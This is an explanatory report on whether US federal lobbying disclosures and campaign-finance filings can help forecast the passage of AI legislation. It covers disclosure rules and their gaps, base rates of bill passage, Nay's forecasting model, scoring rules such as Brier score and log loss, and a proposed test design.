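# Can Political Spending and Lobbying Disclosures Forecast the Passage of AI Legislation?

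## What do the disclosures record, and what would it mean for them to forecast a law?

In the United States, a company may pay people to lobby Congress and may spend money to help elect the candidates it prefers. Federal law largely permits both but requires much of the spending to be disclosed. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file quarterly reports with Congress. Candidates, parties and political committees report what they raise and spend to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance.

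The companies that build AI appear in both sets of records. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. It also cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. Forecasters and journalists often treat such spending as a clue to which bills will become law. It may be one, but the disclosures have large gaps, and they are useful only if they add to the information already available to forecasters.

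### The quarterly lobbying report

The Act defines "lobbyist" narrowly. The person must make more than one lobbying contact for a client, and lobbying must take up at least 20 percent of the time they spend on that client over a three-month period. A contact is a call, message or conversation on the client's behalf with a member of Congress, a congressional aide, the President or certain executive officials, most of them senior or politically appointed.

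The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who receive the reports, explains when lobbyists must register. A lobbying firm must register for a client if it earns, or expects to earn, more than $3,500 from lobbying for that client in a quarter. For an organisation with its own lobbyists, the threshold is $16,000 in lobbying expenses. Registration is due within 45 days. These amounts took effect in January 2025 and will next be adjusted for inflation on 1 January 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*.

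After that, a report is due within 20 days of the end of each quarter, which in 2026 means the 20th of January, April, July and October. A conversation on 1 April may therefore not be disclosed until 20 July, 110 days later, and Congress can pass a bill in that time.

The dollar figure in a lobbying disclosure is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000 if it is $5,000 or more. An organisation's total includes staff time, overhead, payments to outside lobbying firms and the part of its trade-association dues that pays for lobbying. Adding a company's own figure to the figures from the firms it hired therefore counts the payments to those firms twice. Companies' totals are also hard to compare because organisations may choose among three accounting methods. Method A follows the Lobbying Disclosure Act, while Methods B and C follow tax law, which also counts the lobbying of state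 governments and appeals to the general public.

### One AI company's report, line by line

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April through June is a fairly typical example from a company with its own lobbyists. The opening lines give the company's name, San Francisco address and identification numbers. Line 8 gives the quarter. Lines 9 to 11 are boxes for marking an amended report, a final report or a quarter without lobbying. Line 12 is for the income of lobbying firms, so Anthropic's total spending belongs on line 13. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that total as $1.97 million. Line 14 records the accounting method. The signature is dated 20 July, the filing deadline.

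The rest of the form repeats for each general subject, which line 15 identifies by a three-letter code. Anthropic filled it in for seven subjects: computers, science, defense, health, consumer safety, energy and labor.

Line 16, "specific lobbying issues", is the part a forecaster would most want to use. On the computer-industry page it has 25 entries. Some are as broad as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". Twelve are numbered bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, and another is the annual defense authorization bill. The descriptions are brief. The full description for the Chip Security Act is "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which does not show whether Anthropic wanted the bill passed, defeated or changed. The science page repeats all 25 entries and the defense page repeats many of them, so a program that counts mentions would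 find the Chip Security Act three times in one report.

Line 17 lists the bodies that the lobbyists contacted, here the House, the Senate, the White House Office and the departments of Commerce and Treasury. It has no space for the names of members or committees. Line 18 lists the lobbyists and has a column for their earlier government jobs. The computer-industry page lists seven lobbyists and leaves that column blank, though several of them had held such jobs. The law requires these jobs to be disclosed only when a lobbyist first appears for a client, and three of the seven had appeared in the previous quarter's report. In that report, Anthropic (2026) listed one as a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025 and another as a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. Line 19 covers foreign interests, and the remaining lines cover changes of address, affiliated organisations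 and criminal convictions.

In the first of the two quarters, Anthropic reported spending $1,560,000 on lobbying and named three numbered bills. In the second, it reported $1.97 million, about a quarter more, and named twelve. Nobody outside the company can tell how the money was divided among the bills. An average of about $164,000 a bill would be meaningless, because the total also paid for work on regulations, procurement and the federal budget. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) described the quarter's lobbying as focusing on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. That may well be right, but it can't be determined from the form, because line 16 doesn't show how much of the lobbying went to each issue.

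### What the lobbying reports leave out

The missing position is probably the most serious gap for a forecaster, since a million dollars spent for a bill looks the same in the disclosures as a million spent against it. Federal law could require lobbyists to report their position, as some states do. Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) gives examples from Montana, Colorado, Nebraska, Wisconsin and Idaho.

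At the federal level, researchers have had to infer whether groups support or oppose a bill. In *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4 to classify lines in lobbying reports from 2009 to 2022 that named a bill and contained a telling word such as "endorse" or "defeat". This gave 82,421 positions. Another 196,683, about 70 percent of the final dataset, came from cases where the text was too vague. For these, they used a second model that estimates a group's position from its links to bills, lobbyists and other groups. In tests, that model was right about 79 percent of the time and did worst on opposition. They kept only the estimates to which it gave a probability above 90 percent. The second model's inputs include each bill's final status, so a forecast of passage that uses its estimates would rely partly on the outcome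 it is meant to predict.

The disclosures also mostly omit appeals to the public. The Congressional Research Service's 2015 report *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* says grassroots lobbying "is generally unregulated". The Secretary and Clerk describe a corporation that wants a bypass built and pays for advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. Under the Act's own accounting method, the cost of drawing up the plan counts as lobbying, but the cost of the advertising space does not.

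Advisers can also go unnamed in the disclosures. In another of the official examples, a law firm has two lawyers working for a client. One talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent of his time on it but never contacts officials. Neither is a lobbyist under the Act, and the firm does not have to register, whatever the client pays. If the client files reports, its total should include the fee, but the reports would not name the lawyers.

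The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits a sample of filed lobbying reports every year for Congress, found most of them well documented. In *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), it estimated that lobbyists could back up the dollar amount in 94 percent of reports and all of the subject codes in 87 percent. An estimated 22 percent of reports may have failed to disclose lobbyists' earlier government jobs properly. But the Act does not require GAO to look for people who never registered, or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place.

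Some indirect evidence suggests that bills with no lobbying on record may still have been lobbied. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, trained models to recognise lobbied bills and then applied them to bills with no recorded lobbying. The models classified a considerable number of these as likely to have been lobbied. Resembling lobbied bills is only weak evidence that a bill was lobbied, but it is a reason not to treat an empty record as zero lobbying.

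### Election spending

Money given directly to candidates is limited and comparatively easy to trace. For 2025–2026, an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, and the primary and general election count separately, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026*. A political action committee (PAC) that supports several candidates may give each one up to $5,000 per election. Companies may not give to federal candidates from their own funds, but they may set up a PAC that collects voluntary gifts from employees. Anthropic registered one in April 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that each employee may give it at most $5,000 a year.

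A super PAC, by contrast, may raise and spend unlimited sums, including money from companies, if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It must name donors who give more than $200. Most political committees report to the FEC either monthly or, in election years, quarterly. Monthly reports are due by the 20th of the following month, and quarterly reports by the 15th day after the quarter ends. Quarterly filers also submit extra reports around elections. Spending that urges people to vote for or against a candidate appears much sooner, because the spender must report it within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000 for an election. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours.

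Election reports can be much more current than lobbying reports, but they link money to a candidate, never to a bill. A super PAC funded by AI companies may run advertisements about immigration, and its report will list the candidate's name, the amount and the date. Using that report to forecast whether an AI bill will pass requires assumptions about how the winner will vote and whether that vote will affect the outcome.

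Lobbyists and their employers file separate reports with Congress on certain political contributions, due by 30 January and 30 July each year. GAO compared a sample of these reports with FEC data and estimated that 7 percent omitted at least one contribution.

Nonprofit social-welfare organisations and trade associations may lobby, and may spend on elections within limits, but they generally don't have to tell the public who funds them. Their annual tax returns come out months after the year they cover, without donors' names. If such a group gives $5 million to a super PAC, the FEC record lists the group as the donor but usually doesn't show who funded the group. (A donor who gives specifically to pay for election advertising is an exception.) A forecaster who totals the disclosed money on each side of an AI bill will therefore get a figure that is too low by an unknown amount, and perhaps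 by more on one side than the other.

### The path of a federal bill

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill without anyone else's consent. The chamber's leaders or officers then send it to a committee. The committee's chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a markup, the meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never reach a markup.

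In the House, the majority party's leaders control the schedule, and a simple majority is normally enough to pass a bill. In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes. Certain budget bills can avoid the 60-vote requirement through reconciliation, a procedure that strictly limits their content. Both chambers must pass the same text. The President then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one ends in early January 2027.

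Congress also often attaches a proposal to a must-pass bill, one it is expected to enact every year or by a deadline, such as the annual defense bill. The original bill then fails even though its contents become law. The Secretary and Clerk give the example of two imaginary tariff bills that are folded into a larger one, so a lobbyist's reports name the small bills first and the large one later. Forecasters have to decide in advance whether they are predicting the enactment of a numbered bill or of its substance. For AI proposals, the two could have quite different odds.

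### Influence and prediction

If lobbying and passage are correlated, that could be evidence of influence, meaning that money changes outcomes, or of predictive value, meaning that data on money improve a forecast, whatever the reason. People often confuse the two, but either can exist without the other.

Lobbying disclosures can help predict a bill's passage even when the lobbying doesn't influence it. Suppose House leaders decide to bring a chip bill to the floor, and twenty companies hear about it and hire lobbyists to follow it. The bill passes with the same votes it would have had without the lobbying. An outsider who noticed the twenty new registrations before the vote would still have been right to think the bill more likely to pass.

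Lobbying can decide a bill's fate without the disclosures predicting it. For example, a company might spend about $1 million every quarter and always list the same dozen bills. One spring, its lobbyist persuades a committee chair to shelve a bill that would otherwise have become law. The next report comes out weeks later with the usual total and the same dozen bills, so no reader could have used it to predict the defeat.

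Researchers who study influence try to control for lobbyists' tendency to gather around bills that are already advancing, but a forecaster can use that tendency. Lobbying data may therefore still help predict passage even if lobbying has no causal effect. A strong correlation does not show that the data are useful, however, because the forecaster may already know that the bill is advancing.

### Scoring a forecast

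A forecast usually starts from the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. If four of 100 hypothetical bills became law, the base rate is 4 percent. Someone who predicted "no" for every bill would be right 96 times but would not identify any of the four that passed, so accuracy alone is a poor measure for rare events.

The Brier score is one of three other measures that forecasters use. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the bill became law, 0 if not), averaged over all the bills, and a lower score is better. A bill given a 30 percent chance of passage scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if it becomes law and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it fails.

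Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, again averaged. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a bill becomes law after a forecast of 1 percent, the log loss is 4.6, and after a forecast of 0.1 percent it is 6.9. The Brier penalty rises only from 0.980 to 0.998.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures only how well a model ranks bills. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bill that became law had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen bill that failed, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Slobozhan and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.85 for predicting which bills attract lobbying, rather than which bills pass. Their model scored a lobbied bill above an unlobbied one in about 85 percent of random pairs. AUC does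 not measure whether the probabilities are realistic, since halving every forecast would leave it unchanged.

In this example, committees approved ten of the 100 bills. Three of those ten became law, and so did one of the other ninety. The first two rows of the table compare a forecaster who knows only the base rate with one who also knows which bills committees approved.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
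|---|---|---|---|
| 4% for every bill | 0.038 | 0.168 | 0.50 |
| 30% if a committee approved it, otherwise 1% | 0.031 | 0.116 | 0.84 |
| As above, but approved bills get 60% if lobbying was heavy and 1% if it was light | 0.022 | 0.089 | 0.86 |

Suppose first that lobbying was heavy on exactly the ten bills that committees approved. Someone who looked only at lobbying would reach a high AUC of 0.84, but someone who already knew which bills the committees had approved would gain nothing from the lobbying data. The relevant measure is therefore added predictive value, which is how much the score improves when a forecaster adds lobbying data to the information they already have.

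In the third row, the disclosures do help. Lobbying was heavy on five of the ten approved bills, including all three that became law. The Brier score falls by 29 percent, but the AUC barely moves, so a study that reported only AUC would make the gain look trivial.

Even that gain could be luck, because all three laws would still be among the five heavily lobbied bills about one time in twelve if lobbying had no connection with passage. A fair test would therefore estimate the probabilities from one group of bills and score them on later ones, using only reports that were public on the day of each forecast. Because of the 110-day lag, reports of much of the lobbying on a fast-moving bill would not be available to the forecaster.

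## How well can passage be predicted without any data on money?

Models predict passage fairly well without any data on money, using public information about who sponsored a bill, what it contains and how far it has advanced.

### How many bills become law

*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) tested a forecasting model on 68,863 House and Senate bills from 2001 to 2015. Of these, 2,513 (3.6 percent) became law. The rate was 4.3 percent for House bills and 2.5 percent for Senate bills.

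The share of introduced measures that Congress completes fell by about half between 2009–2010 and 2023–2024. LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, counts 10,964 measures introduced and 311 completed in the earlier Congress (2.8 percent), and 19,315 introduced and 275 completed in the later one (1.4 percent), in its *US Congress Legislature*. Congress completed 12 percent fewer measures, but members introduced 76 percent more, so most of the fall comes from the larger number of introductions.

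LegiScan's totals include simple and concurrent resolutions, which cannot become law. The Congressional Record's *Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists 1,184 of these among the 7,121 measures introduced in 2024, about a sixth. Removing the same share from the 2023–2024 total raises the rate to about 1.7 percent. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a new federal bill should therefore start at about 2 percent, not the 4 percent that older research suggests.

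Most laws also pass late in a Congress. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 34 laws from the 2023 session, and its list for the 2024 session has 240. About seven eighths of that Congress's laws therefore came from its second session, so bills still pending at the end of 2023 could not be ruled out. The current Congress started faster, with 72 laws from its first session according to the National Archives' *119th Congress*, and LegiScan's count had reached 101 by mid-June 2026.

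### How the odds change when a bill advances

Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed two groups of bills through three Congresses: about 550 Senate bills per Congress that got beyond committee, and more than 700 House bills per Congress that reached the Senate.

| Bills | Congress | Became law on their own | Became law inside another bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bills past committee | 2017–2018 | 24% | 7% |
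| Senate bills past committee | 2019–2020 | 21% | 10% |
| Senate bills past committee | 2021–2022 | 29% | 18% |
| House bills that reached the Senate | 2017–2018 | 28% | 7% |
| House bills that reached the Senate | 2019–2020 | 28% | 8% |
| House bills that reached the Senate | 2021–2022 | 28% | 12% |

Once a Senate bill gets past committee, its chance of becoming law rises from 2 or 3 percent to between 21 and 29 percent. A bill that has passed the House has about that same higher chance, which hardly varied between Congresses. More than half of the bills that passed the House then died in a Senate committee without any action. Those that got out of a Senate committee usually became law, either alone or as part of a larger package, and only 24 of them died on the Senate floor in 2021–2022.

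Committee approvals and floor votes are public, so a forecaster can use these rates as soon as a bill advances.

### AI bills in Congress

AI bills seem to pass at about the same rate as federal bills overall. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, searched the official status records of 82,967 federal bills from 2015 onwards and found 558 whose titles concerned AI. Of those, 14 (2.5 percent) had become law. LegiScan's totals for the same six Congresses add up to about 1,750 completed measures, which would be 2.1 percent of the 82,967 bills.

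The difference between 2.5 and 2.1 percent is not meaningful, because with only 14 successes the underlying rate for AI bills could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.2 percent. The search also covered the current Congress, whose bills could still pass, so the final rate for these 558 bills may be slightly higher.

Searching by title is also a rough way to find AI legislation. It misses AI provisions in bills about defense, health or trade. It also counts a bill to commission a study the same as a bill to license frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The 2.5 percent figure is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary AI bill, but it doesn't show whether Congress is more or less willing to regulate AI than to fund or study it.

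### AI bills in the states

State legislatures pass over 30 percent of their bills on average, compared with less than 5 percent in Congress, according to Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle in *Predicting Legislative Floor Action*. The rate varies widely by state. In the *2026 State Session Recap Report*, van Erven (2026) counted bills up to 17 August for FiscalNote, a company that sells legislative tracking. Colorado had enacted 69.7 percent of its bills, Utah 52.8 percent, California 34.6 percent, New York 8.9 percent and Minnesota 1.1 percent. California's legislature was still in session, so its final rate may be higher.

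Judging by these rates alone, an AI bill introduced in Colorado is about 60 times as likely to become law as the same bill introduced in Minnesota. A forecaster who used one national rate for both states would make a larger error than any lobbying report is likely to correct.

The closest figure for AI in van Erven's report covers "digital" bills, which also include bills on privacy and the regulation of online platforms. The 15 states that enacted the most bills passed 203 digital ones, or 2.1 percent of all their enactments. Introductions may run far ahead of laws in new policy areas, as van Erven infers from this share, but the share doesn't show it because it depends on how many digital bills legislators introduced. The report also gives passage rates by topic, which range from 20 percent for trade to 36 percent for agriculture. A digital bill in these states therefore had at least a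 20 percent chance of passing, about ten times the federal rate.

That figure probably overstates the chances of AI bills nationally. It covers the 15 states that enact the most, which do not include California, the most active state on digital policy. The figures for Texas and three other states whose legislatures meet every two years come from 2025. Because van Erven sorted each bill by its main topic, a bill on AI in hiring counts as a labor bill.

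### A particular bill or any AI law

The odds that "AI legislation" will pass depend on whether the term means one particular bill or any bill on the subject. Suppose Congress has 99 AI bills, the count that POGO cited for the current Congress, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of becoming law. The expected number of laws is about 2.5. If the bills passed or failed independently, the chance of at least one law would be 1 − 0.975⁹⁹, or about 92 percent.

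Bills on the same subject tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Still, it can be reasonable to forecast both that a particular AI bill will fail and that Congress will pass at least one. Forecasting whether a state will pass any bill is of little use, because all 15 states in van Erven's sample enacted at least one digital bill.

Someone who reads that AI companies have doubled their lobbying may not have a particular bill in mind. If lobbying increased because more AI bills are under consideration, the increase may be a fair sign that some AI law will pass without helping much to predict which one.

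### Bills that become law inside other bills

Most of the rates so far count a bill as a success only if it became law under its own number, but many proposals become law through other bills. Senator Abraham Ribicoff's 1965 bill on car safety never got out of committee, so it would count as a failure. The next year the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced a bill with much of the same language, and it became the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966.

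Political scientists call a bill that becomes law as part of another one a "hitchhiker". They find hitchhikers by comparing the texts of laws with the texts of bills that failed, much as plagiarism software compares essays. *Tracing Policy Ideas* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) sets out the method and applies it to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The researchers compared each section of the law with each section of every failed bill from the same Congress and found hundreds of matches, some of them in bills by Republicans, none of whom voted for the law.

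*More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, 2019) then looked for "hitchhikers", complete bills that had become law inside other bills. The researchers' LegBranch piece, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, reports that about half of the bills that became law over two decades were hitchhikers. Counting these bills doubled the number of members of Congress who could claim at least one success. The sponsors of hitchhikers were more often in the minority party and less often leaders, so a model that learns only from bills enacted under their own numbers will underrate proposals from such members.

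Even that count omits bills that became law only in part or in a later Congress. For 2015–2016, GovTrack, a website that follows federal legislation, used a looser test that counted a bill if at least about a third of its provisions appeared in laws. Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law* reports that 3 percent of bills became law directly, another 1 percent were identical to those, and almost 3 percent more passed the looser test. In total, the contents of almost 7 percent of bills became law at least in part, more than twice the share that became law directly.

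Bills increasingly become law inside other measures. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues found in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* that more bills now pass this way than on their own, though the pattern varies considerably between policy areas. In the Senate figures in the table above, the share of bills that got past committee and became law this way rose from 7 to 18 percent in four years.

AI proposals can also become law inside other bills. The Digital Defense Content Provenance Act of 2023, Senator Gary Peters's bill on tracing the origin of digital media, never became law under its own number. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) reports that most of it became law in the annual defense bill for 2024. A count of enacted AI bills would record it as a failure, or might leave it out because its title doesn't mention AI. In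 an extreme case, none of Representative Don Bacon's 59 bills in that Congress became law on its own, but 11 largely became law as parts of other bills.

If the contents of AI bills became law as often as those of other bills in GovTrack's data, their chance of enactment would be about 6 percent instead of 2.5 percent. That is only a guess, because policy areas differ and AI is closely linked to defense, whose annual bill includes many provisions from other bills. But tracking only bill numbers clearly seems to understate success, which matters for any test of lobbying. A company may report lobbying on a small AI bill for a year and then succeed when a committee copies the text into the defense bill. A model based only on bill numbers would count that lobbying as followed by a failure.

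### How Nay's model works

Nay's model uses a bill's text and a few facts about its sponsor to predict whether the bill will pass. It first represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. A neural network predicts each word in a bill from the average of the vectors of the words around it. Training adjusts the vectors slightly after each error, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

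Nay trained this kind of language model once on bills that had become law and once on bills that had failed. Both versions then scored every sentence of a new bill, giving higher scores to sentences that resembled the bills in their training data. If E is the probability of a sentence under the version trained on enacted bills, F is its probability under the other version, and p is the base rate for the bill's chamber, then Bayes' rule gives

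P(law | sentence) = pE / (pE + (1 − p)F).

For example, if the base rate is 4 percent and a sentence is ten times as probable under the first version as under the second, the result is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.96), or about 29 percent. The text model's forecast is the average of these results over all the bill's sentences.

The ratio of E to F is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a sign appears when the event later happens than when it does not. A forecaster could treat a jump in lobbying as such a sign. If jumps were twice as common among bills that later became law as among bills that did not, the forecaster would raise a 4 percent forecast to about 8 percent.

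Nay also collected facts about each bill's context, but these did not include lobbying or campaign money. The facts about the sponsor include their party's share of the chamber, their time in Congress and on the relevant committees, and any leadership position there. The facts about the bill include its number of cosponsors, chamber, subject, month, length of text, and whether it dates from the first or second year of the Congress.

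A standard form of logistic regression and two standard methods that combine many decision trees each produced forecasts from these facts. Another regression estimated how much weight to give each method. The full model also used the forecasts from the bill's text and title as inputs, so the trees could find combinations, such as wording that helps only when the sponsor belongs to the majority.

The order of training matters most for a forecaster. The model never trained on bills from the Congress it was predicting. Nay first trained it on earlier Congresses and predicted the outcome of every bill in the Congress that began in 2001, then added that Congress to the training data and predicted the next. Nay repeated this for seven tests, the last covering 2013–2015.

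### What text and context added

Nay ran every version of the model twice, once with the earliest text of each bill and once with the latest. For the Brier score and log loss, lower is better.

| Forecast | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the chamber | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Earliest version: text only | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.154 |
| Earliest version: context only | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.131 |
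| Earliest version: both | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.122 |
| Latest version: text only | 0.93 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
| Latest version: context only | 0.87 | 0.028 | 0.118 |
| Latest version: both | 0.96 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

When a bill is new, its context predicts passage much better than its text. Context alone cuts the log loss by 17 percent compared with the base rate, while text alone cuts it by 2 percent. Together they cut it by 22 percent. Models that used only the title did worst, with an infinite log loss, because they sometimes assigned a probability of 0 or 1 and were wrong.

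The results for the latest versions look far better, but they may partly reflect progress the bills had already made. About 87 percent of the bills never advanced and so never had a second version. A bill with a revised text has usually advanced, and the latest text of a law may date from shortly before its enactment. The model could use a text's length and date as indirect signs of this progress. Greater length lowered a bill's predicted chance of passage in the earliest version and raised it in the latest. A text from the second year of a Congress also became a good sign in the latest versions, apparently because it suggested that someone had updated the bill.

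None of the context variables recorded whether a committee had approved the bill or a chamber had passed it, although a forecaster can easily look this up. Part of the improvement from 0.122 to 0.083 therefore probably comes from indirect information about how far a bill has advanced. The model's AUC was 0.96 when it ranked bills on their latest texts, but only 0.85 at introduction.

The Affordable Care Act's predicted chance of passage was 23 percent based on the earliest version of the bill and 60 percent based on the latest. The earliest version was a short bill on housing benefits for members of the armed services, and the Senate later replaced its text with health reform, so the 23 percent forecast wasn't based on anything in the eventual law. The 2009 economic stimulus act is a more straightforward success, with a forecast of 52 percent from the earliest version and 55 percent from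 the latest.

For new bills, the two strongest predictors of passage were the bill's text and the size of the sponsor's party in the chamber. Bills whose sponsors had served more terms in Congress were also more likely to pass. Bills on taxation and on foreign trade and finance had the lowest chances after Nay controlled for the other factors. For tax bills, this may be partly because their contents often end up in larger bills. Nay doesn't claim that any of these factors causes passage, but a factor can help forecast passage without causing it.

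The model was trained on older bills, which became law about twice as often as recent ones, so without retraining it would probably overestimate the chances of current bills. Its ranking of bills may have stayed more accurate, since sponsors in the majority party still have an advantage, but that would need to be tested on recent bills.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Predicting that every bill will fail is 96 percent accurate on Nay's data and would be about 98 percent accurate at 2023–2024 passage rates. A model with 97 percent accuracy on recent federal bills could therefore be less accurate than predicting that they all fail.

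A lower accuracy can be the better result if the test is harder. *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (2025) mentions an earlier model that predicted passage in Congress with 80.13 percent accuracy, using the sponsor's identity, the bill's text and timing. That would be much worse than always predicting failure if the test covered all introduced bills, but respectable if about half of the tested bills passed. The figure can't be interpreted without knowing the share that passed.

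Results are also hard to compare between stages of the process. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012) predicted which bills would survive committee in Congress and found that the text of a bill helped. But more bills survive committee than become law, so good results at that stage would not guarantee good forecasts of enactment. Nay, who started from their list of variables, points out that they also tested their model on much less data.

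Eidelman and colleagues studied floor action in the states, which is when the full chamber considers a bill. Two of them were at FiscalNote, and van Erven's later report came from the same company.

The third author worked there too, so the study comes from a firm with a commercial interest in such forecasts. Eidelman and colleagues report that, on average, 41 percent of state bills receive floor action. Always predicting "no floor action" would be right only 59 percent of the time, which leaves a model much more room to improve on the simplest guess. A forecaster would still have to predict whether a bill that reaches the floor goes on to get the governor's signature.

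### Forecasts from language models

Since Nay's work, forecasters no longer need to train a special model of legislative text. They can give a general-purpose language model a summary of a bill and ask for the probability that it will pass. But the model's training data may include reports of the outcome, a problem Nay didn't have.

Le and colleagues tried the approach on 99 bills, of which 38 had already passed and 61 had already failed. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method identifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.50. The bills came from several countries and levels of government, and a rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal one scored 0.86.

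Language models that read the bill's summary and provisions scored 0.80, worse than this one-line rule, even though the prompt included the 2.5 percent base rate for federal AI bills. Adding a list of earlier events related to the bill raised the score to 0.89, and the whole gain came from the 36 percent of bills that had such events on record. This fits the older finding that a bill's history is more useful for forecasting than its wording.

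But some of the gain may come from hindsight. Le and colleagues took the events from published analyses, many of which appeared after the bill's date. Someone explaining a new law is likely to mention the events that led up to it, while a bill that failed with little notice may get no such article.

The highest score, 0.96, came from a simulation in which eight AI agents discussed each bill for three rounds and another step then combined their views. Because 64 percent of the bills had been decided before the models in that test finished training, their training data may have included many of the outcomes. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the records of which models and bills were used in some of the passage tests are incomplete. The main models elsewhere in the study, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, are far behind the best ones of late 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence of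 how well a current model could do.

Even a real balanced accuracy of 0.89 would be less useful than it sounds. If 25 of 1,000 federal AI bills became law and the method classified 89 percent of each group correctly, it would identify 22 of the 25 laws but also wrongly predict passage for about 107 of the 975 failures. Only 17 percent of the bills predicted to pass would become law. That is much higher than the 2.5 percent rate for all the bills, but about what a forecaster could get by waiting for a committee vote.

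Other recent work predicts votes. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) builds a virtual model of each member and uses it to predict that member's vote on a bill. Some vote models also use campaign donations. Such forecasts help once leaders schedule a vote, but most bills never reach a vote.

### Has anyone added lobbying data?

No published study appears to have added lobbying reports to a good forecast of passage and measured the improvement on later bills. Nay used no data on money. Le and colleagues collected lobbying reports for other parts of their project but did not compare passage forecasts with and without them.

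Some studies come close to testing whether real lobbying reports would have improved a forecast, but none does so directly. *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* simulates roll-call votes with differential equations to explore how climate lobbying might move them. Slobozhan and colleagues predicted which bills attract lobbying, so lobbying was the outcome rather than a predictor. The lack of a direct test is a little surprising, because the data are public and several companies sell forecasts of legislation.

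### A test that would settle it

The test would compare two forecasts for every bill, identical except that one also used lobbying data. The forecast without lobbying data should be as accurate as possible, so it should include the bill's text, Nay's context variables and, above all, how far the bill has advanced. Otherwise lobbying data could seem to improve the forecast only because it reflects a committee vote that was already public.

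Researchers could start with reports from 2009, the first year in Kim and colleagues' data. They could train both models on the three Congresses from 2009 to 2014, predict the next one, and then move forward one Congress at a time, as Nay did. This would test the models on the five Congresses from 2015 to 2024. LegiScan counts 1,648 measures completed in those Congresses, which should be enough to detect a modest improvement.

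Each forecast should have a date and use only information that was public on that date. Comparing forecasts made the day after each quarterly filing deadline, when the data are freshest, with forecasts made the day before the next deadline would show how much value is left when the newest reports are almost three months old. Late and amended reports should count only from the day they were filed.

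The most useful lobbying variables would probably be the number of organisations that name a bill and the number naming it for the first time. The model should count an organisation once per quarter, even if its report names the bill on several pages. It could also include dollar totals, although nobody can divide them among the bills in a report. It should exclude the positions that Kim and colleagues estimated, because their method used each bill's final status.

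The forecasts should also cover both whether the bill itself became law and whether a substantial part of its text did. The second outcome could use GovTrack's threshold of a third of the provisions. Lobbying data might help predict only that second outcome, especially if companies concentrate on getting provisions into must-pass bills.

Researchers would score the test by comparing the log loss and Brier score of the two forecasts on the same bills. Nay's results suggest a benchmark for a useful gain. Adding text to context reduced the log loss for new bills by 7 percent, and using the latest version instead of the earliest reduced it by 32 percent. If lobbying data reduced log loss by 1 percent, they would hardly be worth collecting for this purpose.

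The researchers should also check that the gain isn't due to chance. They could shuffle the lobbying data among bills that had reached the same stage in the same Congress, retrain the model, and repeat this many times. The model should predict passage better with the real data than with nearly all the shuffled versions. When estimating the margin of error, the researchers should treat bills enacted in the same package as a group, since a single vote may decide whether dozens of them pass.

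Researchers should then break down the results by stage. Better predictions for bills still in committee would be the most valuable, because most bills die there and the public record is least useful at that stage. If predictions improved only after a committee vote, lobbying reports would mostly help to separate the bills that leaders intend to pass from the rest.

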